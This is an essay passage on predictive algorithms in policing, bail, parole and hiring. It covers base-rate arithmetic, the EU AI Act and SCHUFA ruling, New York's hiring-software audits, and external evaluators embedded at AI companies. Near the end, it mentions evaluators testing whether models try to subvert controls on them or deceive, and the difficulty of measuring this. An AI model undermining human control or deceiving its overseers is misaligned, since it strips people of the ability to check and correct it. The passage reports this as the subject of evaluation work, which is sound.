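A defender of prediction could blame Pasco on a bad algorithm and bad policing, and ask what would be wrong with a good algorithm. The Homeland Security project that Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier mention, Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), shows how demanding that standard is. Its sensors measured such things as heart rate and the steadiness of a person's gaze as people walked past, without touching or questioning them. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier suspected that the tests relied on role-playing, and they were close to right. In May 2011, Weinberger reported in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.* that some people in the tests were instructed to carry out a "disruptive act". Thomas Ormerod, a psychologist she interviewed, doubted that such role-playing resembled real terrorism, and pointed out that even an iris scan at immigration raises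 most honest travellers' heart rates.

Suppose the reported accuracy of 70% did hold up in an airport. The figure could mean several things, so assume that the system flags 70% of people who intend an attack and clears 70% of everyone else. Assume also that 100 people in a million intend an attack, which is surely far too many. The system flags 70 of them and misses 30. It also flags 30% of the other 999,900, which is 299,970 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is then 70 divided by 300,040, or about one in 4,300. Before the scan it was one in 10,000, so the flag is some evidence, but nowhere near enough to accuse anyone.

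Better sensors would help less than one might expect. If both figures were 99% instead of 70%, the system would flag 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, so about one in a hundred people flagged would be an attacker.

Warnings are more likely to be right in bail decisions because missing court is much more common than terrorism. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) examines records from Kentucky, where 14.8% of released defendants missed court. A test with the same two 70% rates would flag about 360 of every 1,000 defendants there, and about 29% of those flagged would miss court. A tool in real use did about as well. Roughly one in four defendants it scored at five out of six for this risk missed court, so jailing four of them would have meant jailing three who would have turned up. For new violent crime, which is much rarer, up to 97% of the tool's warnings were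 wrong.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch legal scholar, doubted that accuracy was the right test. Her response to the book, *Slaves to Big Data. Or Are We?* (2013), criticizes it for beginning with unwarranted optimism about technology and ending with equally unwarranted pessimism. She thinks both come from the belief that an analyst can have all the data. Somebody always has to decide what to record and what counts as the same kind of thing. Crime data support her point, since a record of arrests depends on where police patrol as well as on who breaks the law. She would rather ask what effects a model has and who bears them, because even correct predictions can lead to unjustifiable discrimination.

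If FAST never made a mistake, it would flag exactly 100 people in the example, and Mayer-Schönberger would still object to punishing them, because none of them has attacked anyone yet. But his principle does not rule out searching their bags. Accuracy matters a great deal for searches, because guards who stop 100 people a day can apologise for an occasional mistake, but stopping 300,000 would shut down the airport.

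### Harm short of punishment

Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, and Jessica Earle argued in 2013 that the harm begins well before anyone is punished. They worried about pre-emptive predictions, which an institution uses to limit what someone else can do. They distinguished these from a lawyer's prediction of how a court will rule, which helps her client choose, and a shop's prediction of which songs a customer will like, which is meant to sell him something. One of their examples of a pre-emptive prediction is a no-fly list compiled by an algorithm. Before such lists, a traveller could generally board a plane unless the government had good reason to believe he was committing an offence. Kerr and Earle wrote that, with the list, prediction replaces the need for proof.

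Kerr and Earle treat the presumption of innocence as part of a broader limit on what institutions may assume about people without evidence that those people can test. This helps with some of the cases that gave Mayer-Schönberger trouble. Someone refused a driving licence because of a forecast has lost an option, whether or not the refusal is a punishment. The drawback is that banks, employers and bail judges all reduce people's options because of forecasts, often for good reasons. Kerr and Earle want people to be able to examine and contest predictions about themselves, which Deegan could not do when the deputies came to the door, but they don't ask for a general ban.

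*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) offers another objection that does not depend on punishment. It argues that when an institution burdens some people to benefit others, it should where possible let the burdened people avoid this by choosing differently. The chapter's example is the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse painkillers. Its inventor wanted doctors to watch high-scoring patients more carefully, but some doctors have used it to refuse treatment. For women, one of the ten items is a history of sexual abuse before adolescence, so a woman in severe pain may go without medicine partly because she was abused as a child.

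This explains what is wrong in a case where the doctor blames nobody. It is also more permissive than Mayer-Schönberger's principle in one respect, because it gives little reason to object to a score built entirely from a person's own convictions, which he could have avoided.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, distrusts prediction itself. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast episode from October 2026, she calls a prediction "a command disguised as a description". She says facts belong to the past and present, so a statement about the future is at best an educated guess. In her view, people usually make such statements because they want something. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) applies this argument mainly to technology executives, whose forecasts come true if enough people believe them and buy the product.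 She also calls surveillance and prediction the two most effective methods of social control.

Her account fits Pasco better than it fits bail. Deputies who expected a boy to be arrested again kept going to his house and arresting him, so the forecast helped cause the arrests it predicted. If a judge jails a defendant because he might commit a robbery, the forecast has the opposite effect, since he is unlikely to rob anyone while in jail. Some forecasts can also lead to actions not worth resisting, such as sending a reminder to a defendant who is at high risk of missing court.

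### How much "solely" lets through

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier would forbid the state from relying "solely" on big data when it judges past actions. Courts and legislators have set limits in similar terms. In Wisconsin, a judge cited COMPAS scores when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison for offences connected with a drive-by shooting. Loomis objected that he could not check the software, which is a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the score was not the "determinative" factor and the judge had other reasons. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that this safeguard fails because a judge who does not know the reasons behind a score can't know how much weight it deserves.

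The Court of Justice of the European Union took a stricter view in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. EU data protection law restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the law by calculating the score and leaving the final decision to someone else. The law still allows such decisions in some circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then usually contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

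The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a ban on judging people by their propensities. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited the use of AI systems to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. Recital 42, which explains the ban but is not binding by itself, lists nationality, address, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough to judge someone on. It also states that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". This wording is very close to Mayer-Schönberger's, but the recital appeals to the presumption of innocence, which is far older than his book.

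The article exempts systems that help humans assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The recital also excludes from the ban forecasts that are not about individuals, such as customs officers' predictions of where smugglers will hide drugs. The ban covers only criminal offences, so an employer may still use AI to predict that a worker will resign.

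Software that scored every resident of a town by age, address and debts would clearly be illegal. It is less clear whether it would still be illegal if the police added previous convictions. A conviction is a verifiable fact, but it relates to an old crime, not the predicted one, and processing it automatically to evaluate someone looks like more profiling. But another part of the Act lists police tools that predict offending "not solely" from profiling as high-risk systems, which are legal if they meet certain safeguards. A parole tool that relies heavily on criminal records would probably be classed as high-risk.

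Pasco's programme might fall outside the Act for a different reason. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which may include a spreadsheet that adds up points.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. As Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains, the amendment added prohibitions to Article 5 on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, both of which took effect on 2 December. It left the ban on crime prediction unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind by 16 months, to December 2027. Until then, a police tool that passes the "solely" test does not have to meet the safeguards meant to make it acceptable.

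A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these figures for the newest ban. Police forces are the most likely to break the ban on crime prediction, and each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. No court seems to have ruled yet on what "solely" means in Article 5(1)(d). The SCHUFA judgment suggests that European judges may look at what determined a decision rather than who signed it, but that case concerned a different law.

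## Algorithmists, accountable data users and the growth of auditing

Limits on how far an official may rely on a score work only if somebody can find out how the score was produced. In *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences*, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier predict that this will get harder. They describe a program by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that ranked the electricity company Con Edison's manholes by how likely they were to catch fire. It used 106 predictors, and she could explain the ranking to the company's managers. With 601 predictors, most of them with very low weights, the program might have been more accurate, but she would have struggled to explain to the managers why they should spend money acting on its results.

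The authors propose a new profession to check such predictions. They also want to make whoever uses personal data answerable for the effects.

### What algorithmists would do

An algorithmist, in the book's sense, is an expert in computer science, mathematics and statistics who reviews predictions from inside or outside an organisation. Algorithmists would examine the choice of data, the choice of model and the interpretation of the results. If someone disputed a decision, the algorithmists would have access to the algorithm, statistical methods and data set that produced it. Like accountants, they would promise impartiality and confidentiality, so a company could let them inspect its software without revealing it to competitors.

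External algorithmists would audit predictions when a court or a regulation required it, and companies could also hire them. They might certify a bank's anti-fraud system, advise a government agency or help a judge with a technical case. The profession would write its own code of conduct, and people could sue members who fell short of it. People denied surgery, parole or a mortgage could ask an algorithmist to help them appeal, much as they now turn to a lawyer.

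Internal algorithmists would work for the organisation whose predictions they checked. They would vet an analysis before the organisation used it and would be the first to hear complaints about it. They would have to look after the interests of the people affected as well as those of their employer. The authors admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but they point to similar jobs, such as the ombudsmen at the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, who often criticised their own papers in public. That comparison is weaker now, because the *Post* dropped its ombudsman in 2013 and the *Times* abolished its equivalent, the public editor, in 2017.

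Their better example is Germany, where companies with ten or more people processing personal data generally had to appoint a data-protection representative. These representatives have existed since the 1970s and have their own training, conferences and professional ethic. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier say they have managed to serve both their employers and the public, though a shared ethic is weak evidence that they can stop a profitable project. The important difference from the newspapers is that a German company could not abolish the post. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law in force since 2018, now requires many organisations across Europe to have a data-protection officer and forbids them to dismiss the officer for doing the job.

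### A prisoner refused parole

Suppose a parole board refuses to release a man after seeing a forecast that he will be arrested for a violent crime. The board's internal algorithmist should have tested the forecasting tool before the board began using it. The man complains to her first. If she stands by the forecast, he goes to an external algorithmist, who can demand the model and the data.

The external algorithmist would probably start with the prisoner's record, because official records can be badly wrong. The American no-fly list of 2004 was so flawed that it included Senator Edward Kennedy, and the authors think an internal algorithmist at the Department of Homeland Security might have prevented this. A parole file can also contain another man's arrest. If the external algorithmist finds such an error, she can remove it and run the model again. If the forecast changes to "no arrest",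 she has shown that the mistake mattered without explaining every variable. This partly answers the worry about scores built from a thousand variables, because a prisoner can challenge a false entry even if nobody can follow the whole calculation.

She would then look at how the board read the forecast. Pennsylvania's tool counts simple assault as violent, so a board that treated its low-reliability forecast of violence as a warning of murder would have misunderstood it, and she could testify to that in an appeal. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who could not check the software behind his COMPAS score, lacked this kind of help.

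But if the record is correct, the tool is as accurate as its makers claim and the board understood the result, an honest algorithmist has to report that the forecast is sound. The man then stays in prison partly because of something he has not done. An audit can't resolve Mayer-Schönberger's main objection, which is why he also wants the law to guarantee human agency. The comparison with lawyers also raises a practical difficulty, since many prisoners cannot afford a lawyer.

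### From consent to accountability

Data-user accountability means holding whoever uses personal data responsible for the effects of that use, instead of relying on consent given at collection. The authors propose it to address unforeseen uses, such as Inrix's deal with the hedge fund, which no driver could have anticipated when she agreed to share her location.

At Chatham House in March 2013, Mayer-Schönberger proposed moving the legal duties to the moment when a company uses the data, with "accountability – and dare I say, liability" for that company. Before working with a hedge fund, Inrix would have to assess whether the new use might harm drivers, but it would not have to ask every driver for consent again. It would be liable if it assessed the risk carelessly. The hedge fund deal would probably pass, because a forecast of a shop's revenue has little effect on the people who drove there.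 Selling the same records to insurers, who might raise the premiums of people who drive late at night, would need much stronger safeguards.

He presented this as a bargain. Companies would face tougher duties but would "gain the ability to reuse data" they had already collected, and he thought this would appeal to them. The bargain is less obviously good for ordinary people. They would no longer have to read notices, which few people read, but they would lose the chance to refuse. In return, they would get a claim against the company if something went wrong, but they could use it only if they found out.

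Anton Vedder and Laurens Naudts, in *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment*, show why people may not know how an algorithm has judged them. One algorithm often works on the output of another, so the person who answers for the final decision may be unable to explain the earlier steps. Algorithms also sort people into unnamed groups that their members would not recognise. An insurer may put a woman in perfect health into a group with a high average risk of lung cancer, and she cannot complain if she never finds out. Accountability would therefore need inspectors who can start an inquiry without waiting for a victim to complain, and external algorithmists could do this if a regulator sent them.

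Vedder and Naudts were writing about the GDPR, which adopted only half of Mayer-Schönberger's bargain. It makes companies responsible for showing that they comply with data protection principles, but it does not give them the broad freedom to reuse data that he proposed. Companies must still collect data for specified purposes and not process them later in ways incompatible with those purposes.

### Sasse's objection and who pays the auditor

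Angela Sasse, who headed information security research at University College London, chaired the Chatham House session and doubted that companies would accept the bargain. She told Mayer-Schönberger that his book was quite optimistic about how data users would behave in the long run. In the preceding weeks, several large companies had lobbied the European Commission to weaken its proposed privacy law, and she and dozens of other professors had written an open letter against this. Cukier asked what was wrong with wanting simpler laws. Sasse replied that the companies wanted "a lot less accountability", not just simpler rules.

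Mayer-Schönberger called the dispute a lobbying battle and said he endorsed all of the Commission's new rules, but he thought they would not help much because they still relied on notice and consent when data was collected. He also denied being optimistic, saying that big data would compromise people's privacy unless governments imposed clear safeguards.

This reply explains his view of the law but does not really answer her objection. If companies dislike accountability, they will lobby against it while trying to gain the freedom to reuse data that they were offered in exchange. The order of reform therefore matters a great deal, because a legislature that relaxed the consent rules first and promised liability later might never impose it. It would be safer to make both changes together, or to let companies reuse data freely only after an assessment that a regulator can check.

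His call for "very strict, government safeguards" also seems to conflict with the book, which presents algorithmists as "a market-oriented approach" that may head off more intrusive regulation. However, he was talking about privacy in London, while the book's remark concerns the review of predictions. The two positions can also be compatible, since the state could decide which predictions need an audit and let people sue over bad ones, while private firms compete to do the auditing. The book allows for this by having external algorithmists act under court orders or regulations.

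The book's hope that the profession will regulate itself is harder to defend. The German representatives existed because the law required them. Accountants, the authors' main model, also owe much of their position to the state. In the 1930s, the US Congress made independent audits compulsory for many companies that sold shares to the public. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to supervise the auditors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

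Algorithmists hired by the companies they audit would face the same temptation, because a company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The authors rely on lawsuits to prevent this, but lawsuits work only when mistakes are discovered. When Enron went bankrupt, everyone could see that its accounts had been wrong. If an auditor approves a parole tool that keeps harmless people in prison, nobody sees how they would have behaved outside, so the auditor has little to fear. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and billing the company for the audit.

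### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes close to requiring some employers to hire an external algorithmist. Before an employer uses software to score job applicants, an independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the software. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the software's maker, but the employer can choose the auditor and pay the fee.

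The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If the software selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a poor ratio can publish it and keep using the software. A rejected applicant might still use the figure in a discrimination case.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only software that largely determines a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is ignoring the law, has decided that the law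 does not apply to it, or does not use such software. The law also has the same weakness as the "solely" tests, since an employer can avoid the audit by giving a recruiter the final say.

Official enforcement did not clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had received only two complaints in the first two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

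Complaints are scarce because a rejected applicant can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision. Even a thorough audit would not help her much, because an impact ratio measures how the software treats women or Black applicants on average. It doesn't show whether the program misread her CV, which is the kind of question an algorithmist was supposed to answer.

### Assessors inside AI companies

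Some AI developers have recently given outside assessors the kind of access that Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier wanted for algorithmists. These assessors examine AI models and the developers' safety practices, not decisions about individuals. The resemblance may be a coincidence. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, he cited the supervisors whom regulators place in banks as a precedent.

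In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

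Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the arrangements that followed were narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access", to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Less than two months earlier, Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need the same access as employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

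The assessors see a good deal, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed at all but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

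An algorithmist reviewing one parole decision might not need to read the staff's messages, because she could answer most of her questions from the model, the data and the prisoner's file. But someone assessing whether a whole company handles its models safely needs to know what its employees are worried about.

On independence, Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its first study under this kind of access, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. A company's accountant is reluctant to offend it for fear of losing the fee, and METR had no fee to lose. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written before the October announcement, still flatly answered no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff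 have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, so even an unpaid assessor has something to lose. Both points are fair, and the second would apply to any assessor a company invited in voluntarily.

At OpenAI, Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like an internal algorithmist. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement is close to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

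The right to publish has already had one serious test. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could not veto the report, but it could remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this to readers, as it was allowed to do.

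METR was also willing to disagree with its host. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to hand over the missing material. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier expected confidentiality to make companies willing to open their systems, and here it probably did, but Parliament has to take METR's reading of the redacted evidence on trust. A court hearing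 a prisoner's appeal should not have to take an algorithmist's reading on trust, and a judge could order the algorithmist to show the evidence to both sides in private.

OpenAI's terms are similar in some respects. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

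Even full publication would leave AI auditors with a difficulty that accountants rarely face. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could cleanly check, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Predictions about people are easier to audit in this respect, because auditors can compare forecasts with later arrests or missed payments, at least for people who had the chance to prove the forecasts wrong.

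The assessors also differ from algorithmists in whom they serve. METR's reports may help the public judge Anthropic, and a regulator could act on them. But if a bank used one of Anthropic's models to refuse someone a mortgage, she could not ask METR's team to look at her application. An algorithmist could help her understand and appeal the refusal as an ordinary part of the job.
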